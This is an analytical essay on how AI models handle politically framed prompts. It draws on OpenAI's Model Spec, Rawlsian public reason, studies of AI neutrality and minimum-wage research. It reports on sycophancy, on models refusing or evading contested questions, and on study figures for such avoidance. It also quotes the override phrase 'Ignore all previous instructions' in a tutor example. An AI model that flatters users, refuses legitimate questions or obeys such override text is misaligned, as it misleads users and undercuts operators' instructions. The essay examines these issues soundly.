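| User | The user, plus defaults such as honesty and objectivity | Anything higher; an explicit instruction from the user or operator displaces the defaults | "Write an argument for this side" |
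| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults | An explicit instruction or a hint from context | Avoid swearing |

The names can mislead. "System" messages here come from OpenAI itself, while an operator's system prompt sits at the developer level.

The model gathers every instruction from the Spec and the conversation that might apply. It discards any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later instruction at the same level has replaced, and any that look like mistakes. Then it follows the rest.

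If a user asks, "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" and nobody has given a competing instruction, the objectivity default applies. The model describes benefits and drawbacks without giving a verdict, as it generally should on moral questions. If the user instead asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the default does not apply, because the user has explicitly requested one side. OpenAI's example of a good answer praises "human scale" and community bonds and does not try to be balanced. In its example of a bad answer, the model refuses because height limits might harm sustainable growth, and so in effect replies with its own opinion of the policy.

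A model can argue the side a user requests and still include a warning. If a user asks it to argue that Stalin was a good leader, the model is supposed to make the case from industrialisation and similar points, but open with an unrequested sentence or so noting that his regime killed millions.

The Spec also covers one-word limits, and it takes nearly the opposite approach to xAI's. When the best answer doesn't fit the format, the model should typically give the best answer that does. It should break the format only if keeping to it would violate a higher-level instruction. For example, if a user demands a "yes" or "no" on whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5, either word would reveal something about the number.

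### Why objectivity yields only to an explicit instruction

If OpenAI had made objectivity a root rule, no user could get a debate speech. OpenAI could also have made it a guideline, like the one against swearing, which a user overrides without mentioning it by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. But then saying "I'm a conservative" might be enough to remove political balance.

Objectivity is therefore a user-level default, which the user can switch off only by saying so. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that such defaults should not "quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit instruction keeps the shift "transparent and legible". Someone surprised by a one-sided answer can scroll up to the instruction that caused it and discount the answer accordingly.

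The distinction also divides the five kinds of framing. An assigned side, a forced choice and a format limit are explicit instructions, which a model following the Spec should normally respect. A declared identity and a built-in premise are not instructions. If a user asks, "So you know how the Earth is flat?", the model should mention the scientific consensus and ask why the user is interested. If the user insists, it should maintain its position without pressing the point. xAI's line thus allowed Grok to ignore roughly the framings that OpenAI wants its models to respect, and did not clearly cover the ones that OpenAI wants them to resist.

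OpenAI keeps the model's judgment out of this partly out of modesty. In March, it argued that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Defaults that change only on request are also predictable, unlike xAI's "may".

Some cases fit the scheme less neatly. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user grows frustrated over a long conversation and finally writes, "I don't want to hear about both sides!" The model agrees to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. The user has explicitly rejected balance without naming a side, so the model has to infer one from what the user seems to believe, though it does tell the user about the change.

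A forced choice with a false premise is even harder. If a user demands a yes or no on whether voters resent the AfD's opposition to border controls, either answer misleads by implying that the party opposes them. Honesty is a user-level default in the Spec that only an explicit instruction can displace, and "one word only" restricts length without telling the model to mislead. But under the rule on formats, the model may depart from a requested format only to follow a higher-level instruction, and honesty is at the same level as the user's request. The October 2025 text does not specify which takes priority. Honesty surely should, because the user asked only for brevity.

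OpenAI has revised the Spec since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a larger revision, on 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around five values, the first of which is "faithfulness to human intent". The order of authority seems to have survived. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", with users still able to override user-level principles explicitly.

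In a passage of the new text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out what the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would decide on reflection as a decision the user has already made. In the same passage, OpenAI also criticises models that follow instructions only literally.

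Another addition may strain the rule about explicit instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should shape a model's understanding of what people want. According to Mowshowitz, the model should use this information silently or naturally where it can, without overriding the details of a request. This is harmless when the stored memory is that someone is a vegetarian, but a memory of how someone votes could affect which examples the model picks in an answer about taxes, and the user would find no instruction in the chat to that effect.

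### When the operator contradicts the user

The Spec gives users much less protection against the operator's judgment than against the model's. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer's message tells the model to answer from the point of view of someone who opposes affirmative action. The user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?" The correct reply begins with "No" and argues against it. An even-handed reply, which would have been right without the developer's message, would violate the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

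That user had expressed no preference. If the user had asked for both sides, the order of levels implies that the operator's instructions would still take precedence, just as the maths tutor keeps giving hints to a student who writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and demands the solution. If a business pasted xAI's line into its instructions for an OpenAI model, the model would likewise have permission to disregard a user's one-word limit. The Spec therefore allows overrides that the operator authorises.

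This weakens the Spec as a defence of deference. The shift is "transparent and legible" only to the operator, who wrote the instruction. The argument that adults may choose their own questions justifies ranking the user above the model's opinions, but not ranking a business above the user. OpenAI trusts that developers who impose "overly restrictive rules" will lose customers to competitors. That may work when users can see the restriction, as with a chatbot that discusses only recipes, but people are unlikely to leave over a slant they have not noticed. OpenAI makes an exception for products such as ChatGPT, where users expect objectivity. There, third-party customisation must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions, and OpenAI has promised not to compromise objectivity through its own system messages.

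### Whether deference is sycophancy

Performing a task is different from agreeing with a claim. A model that writes a speech in favour of a wealth tax at a user's request has not told the user that what the speech says is true. It would be agreeing with a claim if the user remarked that a wealth tax would obviously work and it replied, "You're right". This distinction is the basis for answering the objection that a model which argues for whatever side the user names is just a sycophant.

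OpenAI's example "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." shows the difference between sycophancy and obedience. A sycophantic model would agree that taxes are bad, while an obedient one would argue against the user, as asked, and OpenAI counts the obedient reply as correct. The Spec's rule against sycophancy also leaves room for a model to write a speech the user requests. It requires that the facts in an answer not vary with how the user phrases an objective question, and that the model not change its stance "solely to agree with the user".

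To check whether a model keeps the speeches it writes for users separate from its sincere answers, a tester can ask it a neutral question about the wealth tax, have it write a speech supporting the tax, and then ask the question again in the same conversation. If the second answer has moved towards the speech, the model has not kept them separate. The model should also be able to write an equally good speech against the tax for the next user. If it puts more effort into one side than the other, it is not deferring to users, however it describes its role.

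Following a user's request justifies stating false facts only in some settings. Under the Spec, a model asked for invented government statistics for a satirical article should supply them, because the user has no reason to expect them to be true. The audience for a real campaign speech does expect true figures, so a model writing one may choose those that most help the speaker's case, but the user's request doesn't excuse making any up.

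The model can fulfill some requests only by stating a belief. A user who writes "Who do you support? One word" is asking for a sincere answer, so the model cannot comply by playing a part, and it may have no settled view to report. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate. In the suggested reply, the model says it is flipping an imaginary coin and landing on "YES". This gives the user the choice they demanded and makes clear that the choice carries no information.

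The model also has to maintain this distinction as the conversation continues. A user who asked for the speech may find it persuasive and write, "So it would work, then?" The user is now asking about the world rather than assigning a task, and a model that stays in character at that point is being sycophantic in the way the critic described.

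## The case for giving no verdict

When a user sincerely asks whether a wealth tax is a good idea, a model can give a useful answer without saying yes or no. It can report how much revenue such taxes have raised, explain why people who accept those figures still disagree, and leave the judgment to the user. If the user demands one word, the model says it doesn't take sides and gives the shortest fair account it can. If the user says "I'm a conservative", the account stays the same. The model can still write debate speeches for either side. xAI's February 2026 prompt for Grok came close to this position.

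### One model and a very large public

Hardly anybody objects when friends tell each other how to vote, partly because friends disagree, so across a country much of their influence cancels out. A model's influence might not cancel out if it gives everyone the same advice. Suppose 20 million people ask the same model about a referendum, it recommends the same side to all of them, and one in 200 changes their vote as a result. That would move 100,000 votes in one direction. These numbers are invented, and the problem wouldn't arise if the model persuaded nobody. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can't treat its model's opinions as if they were one person's.

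Unlike broadcasters, though, AI systems tailor political content to each user, usually in a private conversation, as Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. If a model recommended the left-wing party to left-wing users and the right-wing party to right-wing users, the effects on the vote might cancel out. But privacy also makes a slant harder to correct, because the other side can't read the advice and reply to it as it could with a newspaper's endorsement of a candidate.

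### Reasonable pluralism

The size of the audience would matter less if the model could be sure of being right. The American philosopher John Rawls explained why careful people cannot expect to agree on many political questions. His book *Political Liberalism* (1993) starts from what he called the fact of reasonable pluralism, which is that people in a free society who reason well still reach conflicting religious, philosophical and moral outlooks. Rawls attributed this to the "burdens of judgment". Evidence is complex, people give the same considerations different weights, political concepts are vague, and each person judges from a different experience of life. Two people can agree on how much a wealth tax would raise and still disagree about the tax, because one cares more about inequality and the other about property rights.

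Rawls (1997) argued in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that people debating fundamental political questions in a democracy should offer reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, and should not rely on the whole truth according to their own religion or philosophy. He called this public reason. It does not protect every opinion, since he counted doctrines that reject constitutional democracy as unreasonable.

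Rawls's theory does not oblige a company to keep its product neutral, even if it seems to imply that a model's verdict on the wealth tax sides with some reasonable citizens against others. He applied public reason to judges, government officials and candidates for office, and said that it does not apply to universities, churches or "media of any kind". A commercial chatbot looks more like a newspaper than a court. It also can't force anyone to do anything, whereas officials help to make laws that the state enforces.

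Public reason restricts the reasons that judges and legislators give, but judges who follow it still decide cases and legislators still vote. The no-verdict position is stricter than the standard Rawls set for a supreme court, because a model that followed public reason could come out for or against a wealth tax, provided it argued from political values that citizens share.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) holds, without much argument, that the principles behind state neutrality also apply to private AI developers, though it notes that American companies have free-speech rights of their own. A better argument is that a few companies supply most of the leading models, and those models may lean the same way. A partisan newspaper does limited harm where readers can find others that disagree with it. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*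 (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Americans rated answers from five models on 20 divisive issues. Without special instructions, GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all won more approval on average from the liberal side than from the conservative side, while Grok came out about even. If users could choose among models with a wide range of views, this argument for restraint would be much weaker.

Rawls describes political disagreement well, but the case for restraint also needs the facts about scale and concentration. A model that a government deployed to advise citizens would be closer to the officials Rawls had in mind.

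### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI has written much of the no-verdict position into its Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, under the heading "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively stressing or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. OpenAI's stated reason is that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity".

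The argument from autonomy works well against hidden steering, because people cannot take into account facts that someone has kept from them. It works less well against an opinion that the user asked for. A patient who asks a doctor "What would you do?" has not given up any autonomy and can ignore the reply. The argument must be combined with those about scale and reasonable disagreement to rule out open verdicts as well.

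Under a companion rule, "Assume an objective point of view", the model should answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, with the view that has the strongest scientific support. On matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's preference. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but if asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, it should clearly say that these are wrong. OpenAI admits that the rule may be controversial because it leaves the model neutral on some things that people find morally offensive, but says the goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

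A model also shouldn't stay neutral when a question has an obvious answer. If a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and allows only "Yes" or "No", the model should answer "Yes". OpenAI counts a paragraph about the complexity of the issue as a violation. A model can follow a no-verdict rule on contested questions and still accept a forced choice when the question isn't really contested.

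OpenAI's approved answer on taxing the wealthy shows how hard balance is to achieve. It gives the benefits and the drawbacks a paragraph each. But it states in the model's own voice that higher taxes "can generate significant revenue", while it mostly attributes the drawbacks to "opponents", who "suggest" that taxes "could" discourage investment. A reader might conclude that the benefits are facts and the drawbacks are opinions. The answer also gives no figures for either, although economists have studied both revenue and capital flight.

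OpenAI approves two replies to the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In one, the model says that it has no opinions on the topic, offers to present several perspectives and asks why the user wants to know. In the other, it calls the topic complex, summarises what proponents and critics believe and asks for the user's view. The second is better because it gives the user some substance straight away and doesn't claim that the model has no opinions. That claim would mislead if the model's answers on affirmative action consistently leaned one way.

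A model can also give a verdict through its tone. OpenAI rejects an answer that describes the jirga, a traditional council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and then remarks that modern courts should probably replace it. The user had asked only what a jirga was and whether people still used them.

### When silence takes a side

OpenAI concedes that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is "itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Its example is a question about Tiananmen Square. If a model replies "Let's talk about something else", the user learns no more than a censor would allow. The same is true if the model praises the square's cultural heritage and leaves out the massacre of 1989, but that reply is worse in one respect, because the user may not notice that anything is missing. Refusal is still the easiest way to avoid a verdict, and operators worried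 about screenshots may find it attractive.

Fisher and colleagues add that refusal can hurt people who need information, such as members of a minority who want to know their rights. A model that refuses more often on one side's topics is also biased overall, even if each refusal looks neutral. Changing the subject is also risky. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies only that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement of 30%.

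Models can also present several viewpoints or avoid a question when they should answer it directly. Fisher and colleagues wrote questions from 48 statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights, and thought these questions deserved direct answers. GPT-4o gave a direct answer 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Both models date from 2024, and GPT-4o labelled the answers, with 75% agreement in a small human check, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, training a model to be even-handed may also lead it to present several viewpoints on slavery.

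### Whether people accept a balanced answer

An operator might fear that users will leave a model that won't agree with them. Stray and colleagues tested this while trying to define neutrality by what people on both sides approve of. Each answer has two scores, s₁ and s₂, which are the two sides' average approval of it from 0 to 1. The researchers first excluded every answer for which an alternative had higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one has the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Without the first step, an answer that both sides disliked equally, with scores of 0.2 and 0.2, would count as perfectly neutral.

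The researchers took 200 questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to heavily charged, and generated eight answers to each. One was a balanced answer, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs. Others argued for only one side. Then 7,434 people gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

The balanced answers received approval scores of 0.68 from the conservative side and 0.69 from the liberal side. People gave about 0.75 to answers that argued only for their own side and less than 0.5 to answers that argued only for the other. Approval of the balanced answers was therefore within 10% of approval for open agreement. By the study's definition, the balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight types on 60% of the issues, and no other type was the most neutral on more than 15%.

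The average includes some large losses in approval. When the answer included the other side, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

These results are encouraging for the no-verdict position, but the participants were rating answers to other people's questions, so the results don't show how people react when they ask for a one-word answer and receive two paragraphs. Approval is also a poor test of accuracy, because both sides may like an answer that leaves out a fact embarrassing to each.

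### Balance that misstates the evidence

Journalists faced this last problem long before AI developers did. A reporter with no time or expertise to check a claim can quote someone on each side and call the story fair. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied how this habit affected coverage of global warming in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. They drew a random sample of 636 news stories from 1988 to 2002 and classified the 340 that dealt with whether humans were contributing to warming.

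About 53% of those stories gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to the scientific consensus. About 6% stressed doubts about the human role, and 6% presented only the case for it. Most readers therefore saw the question presented as evenly contested, although scientists had reached a fairly clear result. A model that gave each side one paragraph on every question would repeat this mistake for far more readers.

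The usual reply is that balance suits disputes about values and not findings of fact. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who says that giving both sides equal weight checks bias in political stories but causes trouble in scientific ones. But they did not keep to this distinction, because they also counted balanced coverage of what to do about warming as biased, on the ground that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. Inkstain's 2008 blog post *Boykoff Revisited* accepts their finding about the science but objects that they confused it with "the separate question of what ought to be done". This is a good objection, because climate scientists can say how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but their expertise does not settle how much today's taxpayers should give up to prevent it.

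Journalists seem to have learned to separate the two. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* covers 4,856 articles published by 17 sources in five countries between 2005 and 2019. Its lead author, Lucy McAllister, told Cosmos, in *Media coverage of climate change is becoming less biased*, that nine in ten of them accurately reported the science on human contributions to climate change. Historically conservative outlets were significantly less accurate.

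OpenAI tries to apply the same lesson in its rule on objectivity, under which the model should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". That rules out a fifty-fifty answer on whether humans are warming the planet, but it combines two measures that can conflict. Most people in a country may accept a claim about crime that the statistics contradict. On questions of fact, the evidence should surely count for more, and the model should mention the popular view mainly to explain why it is mistaken. On questions of value, evidence alone can't determine how much attention each view deserves, and it is unclear whether the acceptance that counts is that of the user's country, the world, or the people who wrote the training data. The model also has to judge which kind of question the user has asked, even if it refuses to give verdicts.

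### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. No point on the political spectrum is neutral, because a moderate view is also a political view. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can confirm that a model is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. They also raise technical problems. People with their own biases produce the training data and rate the answers, and a model that is neutral on average may still give a slanted answer in a particular run.

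Some of these points are weaker than they seem. The point about moderates counts against a model that recommends the middle position, but a model can describe three positions without endorsing the middle one. The point about inaction applies to refusals more than to informative answers, because a full account may include the weaker side's best arguments. The technical points apply just as much to a model that reaches its own conclusions.

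The point about values is harder to answer. Leaving a decision to the user reflects the view that people should make up their own minds, and someone who thinks a moral truth is too important to leave to individual judgment will not regard the model as neutral. Rawls accepted the same difficulty in his theory, which is for people who are willing to live with reasonable disagreement. A company can likewise describe its model as even-handed among such people, which is a smaller claim than neutrality.

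Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

| Level | Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | Users get confused, or take the facts as an endorsement |
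| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Answers get long, and weak views may look strong |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model gives a biased answer and labels it | The answer may still sway people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Answers are less personal |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's bias | Users hear fewer opposing views |
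| One system | System transparency | The developer documents the model's biases | Users who know of a bias may still be swayed |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different biases compete | Users face contradictory answers, and unsafe models may spread |

They judge each method on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest and falls short only on control, because a user who wants a tailored answer can't get one.

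The list defines "neutral" very broadly. Under reflective neutrality, for example, a model tells conservatives conservative things and liberals liberal things. Most people would call this sycophancy, and Fisher and colleagues fault it on fairness. An operator that promises a "neutral" model therefore commits to very little until it explains which kind of neutrality it means.

The no-verdict position needs two of the eight, reasonable pluralism and uniform neutrality. Reasonable pluralism governs what goes into an answer, and without it a model could give every user the same partisan opinion. Uniform neutrality keeps the answer from changing with the person who asks. Without it, a model could show everyone both sides of the wealth tax but write the better paragraph for whichever side the user already supports.

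## Which political questions have answers

A model that gives no verdict on contested questions has to identify which questions are contested. The other two positions require the same judgment. A model that drops a one-word limit to reach its own conclusion has to identify questions where evidence and argument support one, and a model that answers as asked has to recognise a false premise. Teachers have argued about how to make this judgment since the 1970s, because they have to choose between teaching an answer and opening a debate.

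### Three tests from the classroom

The simplest test is whether people actually disagree. Charles Bailey proposed this "behavioural criterion" in 1971, and an operator could apply it with an opinion poll. But anyone can make a question controversial under this test by disputing the answer. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, notes that the criterion would allow teachers to debate whether the Holocaust happened, because some people deny it. Eighth-graders in California received an assignment of that kind in 2014.

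Robert Dearden offered an alternative in 1981, the "epistemic criterion", which counts a question as controversial if "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason", however many or few people hold them. Michael Hand's "What Should We Teach as Controversial?" (2008) is the best-known defence of this test. Hand wants teachers to persuade students that an answer is true if it is the only reasonable one, and to explain all the reasonable answers without trying to persuade if there are several. He applies the test to moral questions as well as factual ones.

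The "political criterion" applies only to moral questions and resembles Rawls's public reason. Under this test, a moral question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democracy do not settle it. Equal citizenship settles whether women should have the vote, but not whether euthanasia should be legal. Hand rejected the test for two reasons, which Anders and Shudak (2016) set out in *Criteria for Controversy*. First, the line between public and private values limits what the state may force on people, whereas teachers only give advice. Second, a society's current values may be wrong. Anders and Shudak point to divorce, which public morality once condemned, later disputed and now accepts, so the political criterion would have given three different results in turn.

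OpenAI's rule that a model should condemn slavery but take no stance on euthanasia fits both the epistemic and the political criterion. The two criteria differ on questions such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. The political criterion leaves that question open because no public value settles it. Under the epistemic criterion, a good enough argument would settle it, and a model that thought it had found one could start telling everybody the answer.

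### Objections to the epistemic criterion

Hand argues that schools exist to teach people to think rationally, and that if teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, students will conclude that beliefs should rest on consensus and not on evidence. Warnick and Smith, two education scholars, replied in 2014 that this does not follow, because a maths teacher can set a problem without giving the solution and nobody will think it has none. Tillson (2017) accepts their reply in *When to teach for belief*, but the reply applies less well to a chatbot. Students know that teachers set exercises, whereas someone who asks a model whether vaccines cause autism and gets two sides has no reason to think the model is withholding the answer as an exercise.

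Hand also argued that a teacher who persuades students of something not known to be true must be using non-rational methods, which is indoctrination. Tillson disagrees, because there can be good reasons for a belief that other reasonable people reject, and a teacher can present those reasons. By the same logic, a model could give a verdict on a contested question without manipulating anyone.

Tillson nevertheless thinks teachers should not promote such beliefs. He defends the epistemic criterion only for "momentous" claims, where being wrong does serious damage. His example is that smoking causes cancer. If doctors knew this and told only the patients who asked, we would blame them. A user with the wrong election date is in a similar position, and a model should correct the date whatever format the user asked for.

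Warnick and Smith prefer "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher states a view, gives the reasons and asks students to consider why it might be wrong. This is probably the most attractive approach that xAI's line permitted. Tillson worries that sustained advocacy can press a belief on students whatever the teacher intends, and that even a nod or a "that's right" can have some of the same effect.

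Bertucio raises the harder problem that the epistemic criterion works only if people agree on what counts as reasonable, which they often don't on moral questions. Whoever applies it will tend to find their own side reasonable, so in practice the largest or loudest group decides what is controversial, much as it does under the behavioural criterion. Dearden had already conceded that serious people can be "in disagreement precisely over what is controversial". Hand still defends the epistemic criterion, and in *Revisited* (2025) he answers one of its critics' main complaints, which he calls the value worry.

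Anders and Shudak would also ask whether experts in the relevant fields agree. This test helps with facts, because an outsider can find out whether economists agree about a wage law. It helps much less with values, since nobody has comparable authority on what a society owes its poorest members. An operator might therefore do best to use the epistemic criterion for facts and the political criterion for values. The political criterion is cruder, but an operator can publish a list of the public values it relies on, and users can check that list more easily than a model's moral reasoning.

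### Questions that open and close

Diana Hess, who studied how American high schools teach politics, separated empirical questions from policy questions, and settled questions from open ones, in an interview with the education magazine Kappan. Whether humans are changing the climate is a settled empirical question, while what to do about it is an open policy question.

A question can also move from open to settled or back again, and Hess calls such a question "tipping" (as summarised by Learning Forward, 2022). Some of the teachers Hess and Paula McAvoy studied wanted to treat same-sex marriage as settled because they saw opposition to it as equivalent to racism. Bertucio remarks that, for opponents of same-sex marriage, declaring the question settled was another tactic in the dispute. Hess and McAvoy favour a "politically authentic" test, under which students prepare for the debates they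 will face as citizens, even if some of the positions are irrational.

A model can easily misjudge a tipping question, because it learns what is settled largely from training text that stops at some date, and the question may tip afterwards. The effect of minimum wages on jobs, for example, once looked settled. According to *The Sequential Nature of Science* (2025), the best evidence before the 1990s suggested that minimum wages reduced employment, as textbook economics predicts. In 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, and found no loss of jobs. Economists have argued about the effect ever since.

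### Separating facts, values and inferences

Most political questions contain several smaller ones, and the tests work better on the parts than on the whole. Take "Was California right to raise the minimum wage for fast-food workers to $20 an hour?" Someone who says yes might argue as follows:

1. The rise increased most fast-food workers' pay.
2. It cost few jobs.
3. Higher pay for many low-paid workers matters more than the loss of a few jobs.
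4. So California was right.

Claims 1 and 2 are factual, and payroll records can help test them. Claim 3 is a value premise, which payroll records cannot establish. Even if the first three claims are true, California may still have been wrong if a tax credit would have raised pay as much without eliminating any jobs. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no better policy was available, which is partly factual.

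Before it reaches a verdict, a model can use this structure to report the evidence on each factual claim, state the value premise openly and tell the user what else they would have to believe for the conclusion to follow. Factual claims and value judgments are not always easy to separate, though. "Few" in claim 2 looks like a number but includes a judgment about how many lost jobs are too many.

### "Yes or no, did the minimum-wage rise cut employment?"

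Evidence could probably settle this question, which is only about claim 2, if it were clear which minimum wage rise and which measure of employment the question refers to. Lacasa-Cazcarra (2026), in *The Structural Bite*, finds that Spain's 22% rise in 2019 did not reduce youth employment overall. But employers can cut hours while keeping the same number of staff. *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes* (2026) estimates that large American increases between 2011 and 2019 cut the working week of people with little experience and education by just under an hour, while small increases had no detectable effect.

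Suppose the user is asking about the number of jobs in California, which raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 in April 2024. Saying the increase "cut" employment means there are fewer jobs than there would have been without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so economists estimate it from other places. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in California with the change elsewhere over the same period. If fast-food jobs grew by 1% in California and by 4% in comparable states, the estimated effect is a loss of about 3%, even if no restaurant dismissed anyone.

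Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, found job losses in two government datasets, a quarterly census of employers (QCEW) and a set of workforce indicators (QWI). Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used the same datasets and found effects close to zero.

Dube reports results as own-wage elasticities, meaning the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in average pay. This lets readers compare a law that raises pay a lot with one that barely affects it. Since Dube estimates that fast-food pay rose by about 7%, an elasticity of −0.19 means a fall in jobs of about 1.3% (0.19 × 7%). The table converts Dube's other figures in the same way.

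| Estimate | Change in fast-food jobs |
|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, after one year | −3% (QCEW) or −1.5% (QWI) |
| Clemens and colleagues, after two years | about −3.5% in both |
| Dube, ordinary comparison (QCEW) | about −1.3% |
| Dube, comparison places reweighted (QCEW) | about −0.3% |
| Dube, lowest and highest of 32 estimates | about −2% to +1.8% |

The estimated loss depends heavily on which places California is compared with. When Dube gave more weight to places whose earlier employment had followed a similar path to California's, most of the loss disappeared. Timing may also matter, because Dube's QWI data end in December 2024, less than nine months after the rise took effect, and could not show a loss that took two years to develop.

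A third team, Michael Reich's at the University of California, Berkeley, used entirely different data: job postings, payroll software and mobile-phone locations that showed how many workers entered a restaurant. Reich's study found that weekly pay had risen by 11% and employment had not fallen (reported in Fortune, 2026).

Research on other minimum wages does not settle the disagreement. Cengiz and colleagues (2019) examined 138 American increases and found no overall job losses. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reanalysed the same increases and objected that the earlier study measured jobs as a share of a population that was changing. If a state goes from 1,000 jobs and 2,000 people to 980 jobs and 1,960 people, the share stays at 50% and the result does not show the 20 lost jobs. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez hold population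 constant, they find significant losses. But *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), which reviews earlier surveys of the research, reports strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals have favoured studies that found job losses. Correcting for the bias removed almost all of the evidence of harm in one of those surveys, but left a small loss in another.

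So a small loss of fast-food jobs in California looks somewhat more likely than none, and a large one looks unlikely. Under the epistemic criterion, the question is open only within limits, since a reasonable person can believe in a loss of 3% or no loss at all, but not in a loss of 30%. "Probably, but only slightly; estimates range from no loss to about 3.5%" is an accurate and brief answer. If the user will accept only one word, "disputed" is better than "yes" or "no".

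A model's cut-off date could change its answer. In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, Clemens, Edwards and Meer found that fast-food jobs in California had fallen by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country, or 3.2% after they allowed for earlier trends. Dube's and Reich's studies came out the following year, so a model trained only on the earlier paper might answer "yes" with too much confidence.

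Even an agreed figure for job losses would not settle whether the law was good. The Sling, a website on economics and competition policy, argued that even if 27 of every 1,000 affected workers lost their jobs, workers as a group were far better off. Reason, a libertarian magazine, wrote that the law had "transferred wealth from workers who lost their jobs to those who didn't". Both claims can be true. Suppose 1,000 workers each earn one unit of pay, 35 lose their jobs and the other 965 get 7% more. Total pay becomes 965 × 1.07, or about 1,033, so the group gains roughly 3% even though 35 people lose their wages. Someone who judges the law by adding up gains and losses will approve of it, while someone who thinks the state should not put one worker out of a job to raise another's pay will object.

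Some of the remaining disagreement is factual. Researchers could check whether the displaced workers found jobs in other industries, as The Sling suggests they might. Customers also paid part of the cost through higher prices, and estimates of the increase differ too. Reich found that fast-food prices rose by about 1.5%, while *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports increases of 3.3% to 3.6% across restaurants of all kinds in four metropolitan areas.

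### Six requests

The three positions agree more often than their advocates might expect. The table shows what each would have a model do with six requests.

| Request | Set the framing aside | Answer as asked | Give no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who should one support in this war? One word." | Reach a conclusion and explain it | Name a side | Describe the dispute briefly |
| "Yes or no, did the minimum-wage rise cut employment?" | "Probably slightly", with the range | "Yes" or "no", perhaps with a few words of context | Give the range |
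| "Write a persuasive essay for a wealth tax." | Possibly give its own view instead | Write the essay | Write the essay |
| "How did the Democrats steal the 2020 election?" | Correct the premise | Correct the premise | Correct the premise |
| A research form that accepts only A or B | Explain why neither fits | Pick A or B | Decline to pick |
| "Given my socialist values, which policy fits?" | Name a policy, perhaps after questioning the values | Name a policy | Name a policy without endorsing the values |

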